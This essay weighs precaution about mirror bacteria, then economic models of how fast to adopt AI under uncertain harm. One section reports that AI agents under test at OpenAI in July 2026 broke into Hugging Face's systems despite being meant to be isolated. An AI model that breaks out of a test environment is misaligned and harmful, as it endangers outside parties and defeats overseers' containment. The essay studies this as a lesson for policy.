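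*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to mirror life. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on whether mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is less clear, partly because the handedness of glycans, the complex carbohydrates that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from invaders, varies among species. Immune systems might therefore recognise some of the glycans on a mirror bacterium.

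If several parts of the immune system turned out to recognise mirror bacteria, the warning about them would be much weaker. But experiments on separate molecules cannot show how a living organism would evolve and spread outdoors. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an autumn 2026 article in The Straits Times by researchers at the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that nobody can confirm the claims about deadly infections and unchecked spread without creating the organism.

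Weakened strains, which made gene splicing safer, would help less with mirror bacteria. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. But Adamala and colleagues argue that it could evolve out of this dependence, that laboratories have accidents, and that once the organism existed, someone could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Even if it never left the laboratory, other people could copy the method and leave the safeguards out.

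Treatment after a release would be limited too. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that a few existing antibiotics might work and chemists could probably develop others, but that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Hanks, writing for the news site The Debrief, quotes the technical report as saying that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria might reduce their numbers but would have little chance of preventing large and irreversible harm.

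### From a warning to the first limits

Until recently, public bodies funded work toward mirror bacteria. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Ireland reports that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned such projects, and that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

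In 2025 scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the warning organise discussions, had asked for the National Academies workshop, so that workshop was not a fully independent check on their argument. Participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create it. Britain's main public research funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

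Official statements became stronger in 2026. In February, the WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and had few foreseeable benefits. In March, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists, funders and officials continued the discussion in Singapore on 28 and 29 September.

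The strictest limit on this research may be in the United States. The Straits Times reports that in July the US government barred federal funding for attempts to make mirror organisms, and that it now counts such work as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make an organism more harmful. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* says only that US government documents mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions. A funding ban would not cover private laboratories, and no binding worldwide prohibition exists.

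Detection is at an even earlier stage. News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell* describes an October 2026 proposal to stain cells with fluorescent dyes and look for differences in the polarisation of the light the stained cells give off. The inventors have not shown that the method would detect a mirror organism.

### What the chemists want to protect

Mirror molecules are already useful. The body's enzymes can't easily break them down, so a mirror drug can last longer and provoke a weaker immune reaction. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Chemists are also developing mirror molecules to treat cancer and infections, and mirror DNA could store data durably.

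Zhu (2025), whose group at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image molecules, says that prohibiting the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial. But he fears that restrictions meant to prevent mirror bacteria, which he thinks are still very far off, will stop useful chemistry now. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium has hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, many of which nobody has yet characterised.

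Others doubt the hazard itself. According to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, David Van Valen, who founded a company that develops mirror drugs, called most of the concerns overblown. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, another founder in the field: "we should not restrict research too early". Both founders have a commercial interest, and Zhu also declares competing interests. But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, has also called the concerns very theoretical and said that bans on research and funding are premature.

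Adamala and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by recommending no new restrictions on most mirror molecules. They would stop people from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of the ingredients. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Cells use ribosomes to make proteins, so a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and is still years from success. Some scientists object to making one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell.

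Zhu proposes tightening the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to build, so he expects there would still be time to regulate. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

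A recent result shows how difficult it would be to use Zhu's checkpoint. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. According to the Straits Times article, it is not alive. People could reasonably disagree about whether SpudCell had nearly reached the checkpoint or was still far from it, and those with the most to lose from regulation would have a strong incentive to say it was far away. A checkpoint is useful only if people agree beforehand on what counts as reaching it and what they will do then.

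Zhu's argument is weaker when he compares early limits on mirror biology to banning gene cloning long before anyone could use it to produce insulin. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and patients could still buy insulin made by bacteria by 1982, but that pause was narrow and brief. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, by a RAND Corporation writer in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls for a much wider gap between permitted research and mirror organisms. It argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe could not make the organism alone, so legitimate scientists must not do most of the work for them. It accepts that this might rule out some beneficial uses.

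### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. The Rio Declaration says that where serious or irreversible damage is threatened, lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost ...". It doesn't specify which measures to take, and it allows governments to reject those that aren't cost-effective.

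The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. It applies to any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Both wordings support a ban on creating mirror bacteria, but they differ on mirror molecules. Zhu notes that some of these molecules could be toxic, or so useful and durable that they become pollutants. This is a threat of harm, so under Wingspread their makers would have to show that they were safe. Under Rio, a regulator would first have to ask whether the damage could be serious or irreversible and whether a restriction would be worth its cost.

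Like Wingspread, the recommendation in *Science* puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror bacteria, but like Rio, it applies only where the possible harm is grave. Wildavsky's objection that nobody can prove a new thing harmless partly applies here, since full proof would require creating the organism. But experiments on immune proteins could supply a good deal of evidence, so the burden is heavy but doesn't amount to a permanent ban.

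### Gardiner's conditions for preparing for the worst

Neither wording explains when people should let the worst case decide. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He started from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it could never cross a street, because the worst outcome is death.

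Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. The rule is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a policy by inventing a disaster. Crossing a street fails the first two conditions, since people know roughly how dangerous it is and have good reasons to reach the other side.

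There are no reliable probabilities for the risk from mirror bacteria. Michael Kay, a biochemist who co-wrote the warning, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. A follower of Savage could still assign a probability, but it would rest on a chain of inferences that no one has tested as a whole.

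People would also give up little by never making mirror bacteria. Their main practical use would be to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. The Government Office for Science takes this use more seriously than the WHO does, noting that chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities. Even so, people would lose only a cheaper way to produce some drugs. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people hoped to use for large excavations.

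Widespread lethal infection is an unacceptable outcome. It is also realistic in Gardiner's sense, because biologists can describe how it would happen and have evidence for several of the steps. The case for precaution is stronger in this respect than it was for particle colliders, because similar collisions had already occurred many times in nature without harm.

Maximin favours the cautious option because of the minimum it guarantees, but one country's restraint guarantees no such minimum if a laboratory elsewhere goes ahead. The worst outcome of restraint is then a mirror bacterium made by someone else, which the cautious country may have no means of detecting. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a ban that nearly everyone observes, together with research on detection and treatment that doesn't involve building the organism, rather than abandoning the whole subject.

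The conditions make Gardiner's principle nearly trivial for mirror bacteria, because anyone would give up a small benefit to avoid a possible catastrophe. Still, the 2019 grant shows that people can get even an easy decision wrong when nobody has examined the danger. The second condition matters more for the mirror ribosome, because its possible benefits include new medicines. Gardiner's principle no longer gives a clear answer in that case, and people have to weigh the benefits against a less direct danger.

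### Ruin and the limits of averages

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In "The Precautionary Principle" (2014), he and four co-authors argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when one possible outcome is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, because anyone who is ruined can't collect later gains to offset the loss.

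Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 90% chance of tripling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average result of one bet is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times the stake. After 20 bets, the average is more than 400 million times the original stake, but the gambler has only a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of having any money left. The average is so high because a few gamblers win enormous fortunes, while most end up with nothing. Similarly, a risk that looks tolerable once, such as the risk of nuclear war in a given year, can be ruinous when people keep accepting it.

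Taleb and his co-authors reserved the precautionary principle for harm that can spread through a whole system, and thought ordinary risk management was enough for harm that stays local. They also trusted natural variation more than human design, because countless small natural changes over a very long time have not destroyed life.

This fits mirror bacteria much better than the genetically modified crops to which they applied it. Genes also move between species in nature, and it is hard to describe how a faulty crop would ruin the planet. Mirror bacteria could multiply and spread without help, and as far as anyone knows, evolution has never produced one. Zhu mentions the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed unnoticed. If someone found them, their long presence would be reassuring about organisms of the same kind, as cosmic rays were about colliders. Without such a discovery,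 there is no natural record to rely on.

The argument from ruin still lacks a threshold for how likely ruin must be to justify precaution. If any chance is enough, the argument rules out almost everything, and it can't settle cases where both acting and refraining could end in ruin. This matters little for mirror bacteria, because biologists have described a plausible route from them to disaster, and nobody has described how humanity would be ruined without them.

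### When precaution costs too much

In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein mainly objects that a strong precautionary principle can forbid both action and inaction. A regulator who blocks a new drug prevents its side effects but leaves patients with the disease it would have treated. If any threat of harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids blocking the drug as well as approving it. Sunstein argued that people miss this because they look at only some of the dangers.

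This objection is strong against a ban on all mirror chemistry, which could deprive patients of useful medicines, and against a very wide firebreak. It barely applies to a ban on making mirror bacteria, because not making them creates no comparable danger. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, provided that regulators also consider the costs and dangers of their precautions.

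Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a rival to precaution. He highly valued the freedom to innovate and wanted people to count the opportunities lost through a restriction as fully as the harm it prevents. He put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He would give immediate and well-established threats priority over distant and speculative ones, which favours Zhu's side, but he would also give irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, which favours the case for the warning. Someone could therefore accept most of More's principle and still oppose creating mirror bacteria, because little is lost by not making them.

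The case for precaution depends heavily on the benefits that people forgo. Suppose a technology will save a certain number of lives if all goes well and kill all 8 billion people now alive if it goes wrong. The expected gain and loss are about equal when the chance of disaster is the number of lives saved divided by 8 billion.

| Lives saved if all goes well | Chance of disaster at which gain and loss balance |
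|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | about 1 in 80 |

The first row probably overstates the benefit of mirror bacteria, because most of the drugs they might produce could come from other sources. To justify making them even on that row's assumptions, someone would have to show that the chance of killing everyone was below about one in 800,000, and no present evidence could support a figure so low. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning therefore leads to the same conclusion as maximin and the argument from ruin.

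They disagree about a technology in the last row. If the chance of disaster were one in 1,000, refusing the technology would cause 100 million deaths to avoid an expected 8 million. Sunstein's and More's objections would then be serious, and Gardiner's second condition would fail because people would care a lot about the gains. Someone who also counted future generations would accept far less risk in every row, but would still have to justify the deaths that refusal caused.

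### Was the obstacle disbelief?

Dupuy thinks disbelief delays action more than doubt does. This is also an objection to the precautionary principle, which treats lack of scientific certainty as the obstacle. If he is right, a rule for acting under uncertainty does not address the main cause of delay.

The history of mirror life partly supports him. In 1992 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay published on the same day as the 2024 warning, when the biologist George Church was asked about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect people. The American grant for mirror cells came nine years later. The main idea had been in print since 1992, but few people seem to have taken it seriously.

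Dupuy's account fits later events less well. Once a group examined the danger in detail, Church and other sceptics changed their minds, even though their professional interests had not changed, and some gave up a goal they had worked towards. This suggests that the earlier inaction came largely from a lack of proper study, which is closer to ignorance than to disbelief. The danger was also fairly easy to accept, because the remedy was not to build something that did not yet exist, and most of the related research could continue. David Fleming's observation that people recognise dangers they think they can solve would therefore predict the same change of mind.

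Officials and funders may be harder to convince. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts and policymakers at first thought self-regulation might be enough. When her colleagues described specific ways the technology might spread or become a weapon, many of the experts judged the existing rules insufficient. Dupuy would expect a vivid account of the future to have this effect. But a vivid account can make an unlikely event seem likely, so the change in the experts' opinions is not evidence that the danger is real. The experiments on immune recognition could provide such evidence.

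## Deploying AI: whether to learn about harm first or by using it

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, but many millions of people already use AI systems. This use produces evidence about what the systems do and exposes people to any harm they cause. Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt a possibly dangerous technology when it expects to know more later. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about where the knowledge will come from and whether people could still withdraw the technology afterwards.

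### Why expected information favours waiting

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, the economist Claude Henry showed that the prospect of learning more raises the value of not taking an irreversible step.

We can return to the town that could drain a marsh, this time with invented numbers. Draining would bring in 1 this year. From next year, the drained land will be worth either 10 more than the marsh or 8 less, with equal probability. If the town drains now, it can expect 1 + (10 − 8)/2 = 2. If it waits a year and learns nothing, it can expect only (10 − 8)/2 = 1, so it should drain now.

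Now suppose that a survey next year will show which outcome is true. If the town waits, it can drain the marsh only if the news is good, so it can expect 10/2 = 5. Draining now is still worth 2, because the town can't use the survey once it has drained the marsh. The survey therefore adds 4 to the value of waiting. If the town could restore the marsh at no cost, it should drain at once and expect 1 + 5 = 6.

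Economists call the extra 4 "quasi-option value". It does not depend on any dislike of risk, since the town only compares averages. It does require the survey because, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

### Learn then act, or act then learn

The marsh is a simple case because the town either drains it or doesn't, and a gain of 10 counts ten times as much as a gain of 1. With most pollutants and technologies, people choose how much to use, and a loss twice as large can be more than twice as bad.

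Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product that people use in two periods. Any damage comes in the second period and depends on how much of the product has built up by then. Research between the two periods gives people a better idea of how harmful the product is. The researchers examined whether the prospect of better research should make people use less at the start.

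Better research lets people match their later efforts to the true danger. Because they will waste less, they can expect to be better off, which gives them less reason to make sacrifices now. This favours "learn then act", in which people keep using the product and cut back only if the research shows they need to. But bad news would be harder on people who had already used a lot, since they would have to cut back sharply. This favours "act then learn", in which people reduce their use before the results arrive.

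The balance depends on how people value consumption. Let v(c) be the wellbeing that someone gets from consuming an amount c. More is better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Two quantities describe the curve:

A = −v″(c) / v′(c)

P = −v‴(c) / v″(c)

Gollier and colleagues concluded that better information justifies earlier prevention only if absolute prudence (P) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (A). Absolute risk aversion measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls, and so how much someone would pay to avoid a small gamble. Absolute prudence measures how much more someone would save if their future income became less certain. The case for learning first depends on risk aversion, while the case for acting first depends on prudence.

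Requiring P to exceed 2A is demanding. In one standard family of curves, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, where γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption, c, rises. P then exceeds 2A only if γ is below 1. When γ is 1, an extra unit is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, so the condition requires the value of extra consumption to fall more slowly than that. Published estimates of γ ran from 0.1 to 100.

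In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information reduced the best first-period use from 10 units to 4. When people also could not remove the product faster than it decayed, the best amount fell below 2. With γ at 2 and no such limit, better information increased first-period use. With γ at 1, it made no difference unless the limit on removal took effect. Gollier and colleagues point out that many climate models of the time set γ at 1, which might explain why the modelers found that learning hardly affected the best policy.

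Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so information may still favour restraint in a particular case when the condition fails. The simulation with γ at 2 supports them, because some improvements in information slightly reduced early use once removal was limited. The condition is better understood as the requirement for guaranteeing restraint whatever form the new information takes. Even so, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the economic case for keeping more options open under greater uncertainty is weak, because other effects can outweigh it.

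Two of the main economic models of AI adoption avoid this complication by counting gains and losses in proportion to their size, as in the marsh example. They differ on whether time alone will reveal the harm.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning by waiting

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked whether it could ever make sense to slow down a promising technology. They imagined an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even if the models turn out to harm learning.

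In this model, society learns by waiting. If the technology is dangerous, there is a fixed chance each year that the danger will come to light, however few sectors use the technology. Suppose society initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a real danger would come to light at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without bad news, society's estimate should fall to about 14%, and after twenty to about 5%.

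A sector should switch when its yearly gain is greater than the loss it risks:

yearly gain > µ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

The yearly gain a sector needs to justify switching to the technology depends on the current belief that the technology is dangerous, the yearly rate at which a real danger emerges, the chance that the sector would be stuck, and the size of the loss. If the chance of being stuck is one half and the loss is 100, the sector needs a yearly gain of 1.5 at the start, about 0.7 after ten years in which no danger emerges, and about 0.3 after twenty. Sectors that could do little harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence in the technology grows.

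Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, and they admit that this is surprising. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so rapid improvement raises the possible loss. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay hardly reduces them. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state more carefully that the result holds when the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

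Private firms may adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government cannot set them, it may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that a society learns about a technology at the same speed however widely people use it. They adopted it mostly for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That argument is reasonable for dangers that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory, but less so for dangers that depend on how millions of people change their behaviour.

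### Gans: learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his main model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and greater use makes discovery more likely.

In the model's first of two periods, a planner adopts some fraction x of the technology, and in the second the planner chooses again. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that if the technology is harmful it also does damage of 4. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. The technology is harmful with probability µ, and if it is, the harm is discovered in the first period with probability x. The formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebra errors, so the results here come directly from these payoffs.

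If the planner could never learn anything, the technology would be worth adopting when the chance of harm, µ, is below 25% (1 > 4µ).

Now let the planner learn, and suppose that adoption is reversible. Someone who plans to adopt fully in the second period unless harm appears can expect

(x + 0.9)(1 − 4µ) + 2.7µx

The part before the plus sign is the average return without any news, and 2.7µx is the value of news. With probability µx the harm appears, and the planner then avoids a net loss of 3 in the second period. Avoiding that loss is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 today. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption is worth 1.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 = 0.43 and never adopting is worth 0, so the planner should adopt fully, despite expecting to lose 0.2 in the first period. Partial adoption would be worse, because more use brings more information and the planner can reverse all of that use. Full adoption remains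 worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot withdraw the fraction x, and bad news protects only the remaining 1 − x. The expected value becomes

(x + 0.9)(1 − 4µ) + 2.7µx(1 − x)

Early use still brings information but leaves less for the information to protect. The best compromise is

x = 1/2 + (1 − 4µ) / 5.4µ

with full adoption if this comes to more than 1. At a 20% chance of harm, x is about 69%, which is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for adopting everything at once and 0.18 for adopting nothing until the second period. At 30%, the formula gives 38%, but that is worth −0.07, so the planner does better never to adopt.

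| Chance of harm | First-period adoption with no learning | With learning, if reversible | With learning, if irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | full | full |
| 20% | full | full | 69% |
| 27% | none | full | 45% |
| 30% | none | full | none |
| 40% | none | none | none |

The last column shows that the prospect of learning can either slow irreversible adoption or speed it up. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt the technology fully, while one who could learn has reason to adopt less, as Arrow and Fisher would expect. At 27%, a planner who could not learn would not adopt it at all, while one who could learn has reason to try it on a limited scale.

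Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours deploying AI quickly, especially when people can reverse the deployment, and he keeps that conclusion in the published version (Gans 2025). He has familiar harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophe mainly as a separate worry about more advanced systems.

If better defences cut the damage from 4 to 2, full reversible adoption at a 30% chance of harm is worth 1.03 instead of 0.43. The value of news falls from 0.81 to 0.27, because a society that can cope with an accident has less need to find out early whether one is coming. Gans also recommends paying for research on alternative designs, because a regulator who discovers a fault in the dominant design needs something to switch to.

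### When a laboratory can do the learning

Gans compared this with "lab learning", in which researchers look for harm without anyone adopting the technology. Suppose tests detect a real harm half the time. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 20%, waiting for the tests is worth 0.45, slightly more than the best partial adoption. At 30%, waiting is worth about 0.23, so a technology the planner would otherwise reject becomes worth adopting if it passes. If adoption is reversible, full use at 30% is worth 0.43, which is still better than waiting.

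Tests are less reliable when the laboratory differs from the outside world. Gans gives education as an example. A short trial might show that AI makes work harder to assess and discourages students, but miss new ways of learning that take longer to develop. Tests can also miss dangers, since a social media algorithm may seem harmless in a trial and change people's behaviour only once it is widely used.

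Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator decide case by case whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a trial in a "sandbox", a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would release the system or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on harm because beliefs about the risks differ and a regulator cannot see what each developer expects. In a 2024 column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans took a more cautious position than the general conclusion of his model suggests. He recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause because the consequences of AI may be hard to reverse.

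### Silent harm and final harm

Gans's argument for speed depends on use revealing the harm in time. In his model, one period of full use always reveals it, whereas CFCs were in use for more than forty years before anyone saw the damage. If full use instead reveals a real harm with probability q, then at a 30% chance of harm, full reversible adoption is worth 0.81q − 0.38, which is negative if q is below about 47%. On these numbers, someone who doubts that wide use would soon expose a hidden flaw in an AI system should not adopt the system, even if withdrawing it would be easy.

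An existential catastrophe raises another problem, because the first harm could leave no second period. The model measures everything relative to a world without AI, so a planner who finds harm and withdraws the technology gets 0 in the second period. A planner who dies gets less than 0, because they also lose the rest of the world.

To correct this, let W be the value of everything else in the second period, measured in units of AI's benefit. Full adoption at a 30% chance of harm is then worth 0.43 − 0.27W, which is worse than never adopting if everything else is worth more than about 1.6 times AI's benefit. If W is 100, full adoption is better than never adopting only when the chance of harm is below about 2%, compared with 39% when people survive to correct the mistake.

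Learning by doing can therefore be a good policy for errors that people survive. It can also help with a catastrophic danger if smaller accidents have the same cause and happen first. Whether a particular danger meets these conditions is an empirical question that can't be settled with either economic model.

### A limit on speed

A real society learns in both ways at once, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology, meaning how widely to deploy it or how far to develop it, and can never reduce the scale afterward. It can learn by increasing the scale or by keeping the scale fixed while time passes. Some facts emerge only from both together, such as a side effect that appears after people have used a powerful version for long enough.

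The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is at least as eager as society to go ahead, because it bears less of the harm or takes more than its share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can deal with both problems through an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and decides for itself.

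The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets the outcome the regulator planned. If the firm stops short, it has found a reason to hold back, and because the firm is more eager than society to proceed, that reason is strong enough for society too. On average, the regulator therefore does at least as well as if it controlled the technology itself, whatever the firm knows.

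With Gans's numbers, if there is a 20% chance of harm and adoption cannot be reversed, 69% adoption in the first period is best for society. A firm that bore only half of the net loss would want full adoption, so a cap at that level would hold it to 69%. If the firm privately learned that the technology was certainly harmful, it would stop voluntarily, because it would still bear half of the loss.

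Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and is one the regulator would still want to follow at every later date. This matters because firms can ignore a rule if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

The theorem doesn't settle how fast AI should advance. To set the cap, a regulator must already have some idea of the danger and be able to measure how far a technology has advanced. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out competition between developers. But the regulator in the model can act without knowing everything the firm knows, and it doesn't have to choose between waiting and trying the technology. It can allow a limited increase, see what happens during a fixed period, and then decide on the next increase.

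### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the intrusion in August. METR reported that the agents should have been isolated. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

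This partly supports Gans's view. The intrusion did limited harm and revealed a fault, and people could respond to it. OpenAI could pause because it still controlled the models. A pause gives a company time to correct a fault, though it doesn't show that the company has succeeded.

But the agents were taking part in a test, and in Gans's model, tests cause no harm. When the system under test can look for ways out, the test may endanger other people. Mirror bacteria would pose the same problem, because even a laboratory experiment could release them. AI developers can therefore treat tests as a safe alternative to learning by doing only if the tests are well contained.

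### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so the companies can correct a fault, block a user or shut the model down. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. If a fault appears later, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall copies people already have.

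Publishing weights is thus much closer to Gans's irreversible case, and it is also hard to do partially. A developer can limit access to a model on its servers to 69% of its customers, but anyone with a copy of published weights can make more. The useful comparison is therefore between publishing at once and running the model on company servers first. On the earlier numbers, publishing at once is worth 0.38 at a 20% chance of harm and −0.38 at 30%. Running the model on servers first is worth 0.92 and 0.43 at those same probabilities, and the whole difference comes from being able to withdraw it.

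These figures favour a trial period before publication, but they leave out some benefits of open models. Outside researchers can study them more closely, and people who cannot afford a company's service can build on them. A trial on company servers is also an imperfect test of what happens after publication, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. A better trial would include attempts to remove them.

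Keeping the weights private doesn't make adoption fully reversible. Someone could steal them, and firms and schools may come to depend on a service so heavily that a government would hesitate to shut it down, as Collingridge warned about technology in general. The company would still be technically able to stop the service, an ability it gives up if it publishes the weights.

### The evidence dilemma

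In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can advance quickly, so governments may have to decide how to respond to a risk before there is much evidence about it. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready, and it may then be too late to protect people.

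This resembles the choice between "act then learn" and "learn then act", but with a deadline that the government doesn't know. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner who waits steadily learns more about the technology. But if developers replace that technology every few months, some of what researchers have learned may be out of date before a government can use it, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

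Bengio and his colleagues described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can prepare measures in advance and bring them into force when specific evidence of danger appears, which suits harms that start small and produce early warning signs. Or regulators can require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. This is better for steps such as publishing weights, because copies cannot be recalled if evidence of danger appears later. Both approaches require someone to decide how much evidence is enough.

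### When safety research should come first

Waiting can give people time to learn how to make a technology safer, as well as how dangerous it is. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a laboratory should stop improving its AI systems and work on safety. (Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not Joshua Gans.) In his model, safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous.

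A month's pause is worth roughly

mA − w

where m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of living with the current model for another month. The pause helps if the research removes more future danger than people face while they wait.

Gan bases his numbers on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the scenario has a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time, and a total hazard of A gives a 1 − e^(−A) probability of that loss. A 75% chance means A is 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the total hazard by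 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117.

A pause becomes less valuable as development continues, and by month 16 its value is negative, because the current model is dangerous to live with and little danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. Early in the scenario, the current model is safer and more of the danger lies ahead. If the laboratory pauses for twelve months at the start and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

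It might be better to continue first and pause later if more capable models made safety research more productive, or if methods developed for weak models stopped working on strong ones. Gan tested both possibilities:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to begin the pause | Chance of catastrophe with a pause at the start | Chance with a pause at the best time |
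|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| three times as high | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
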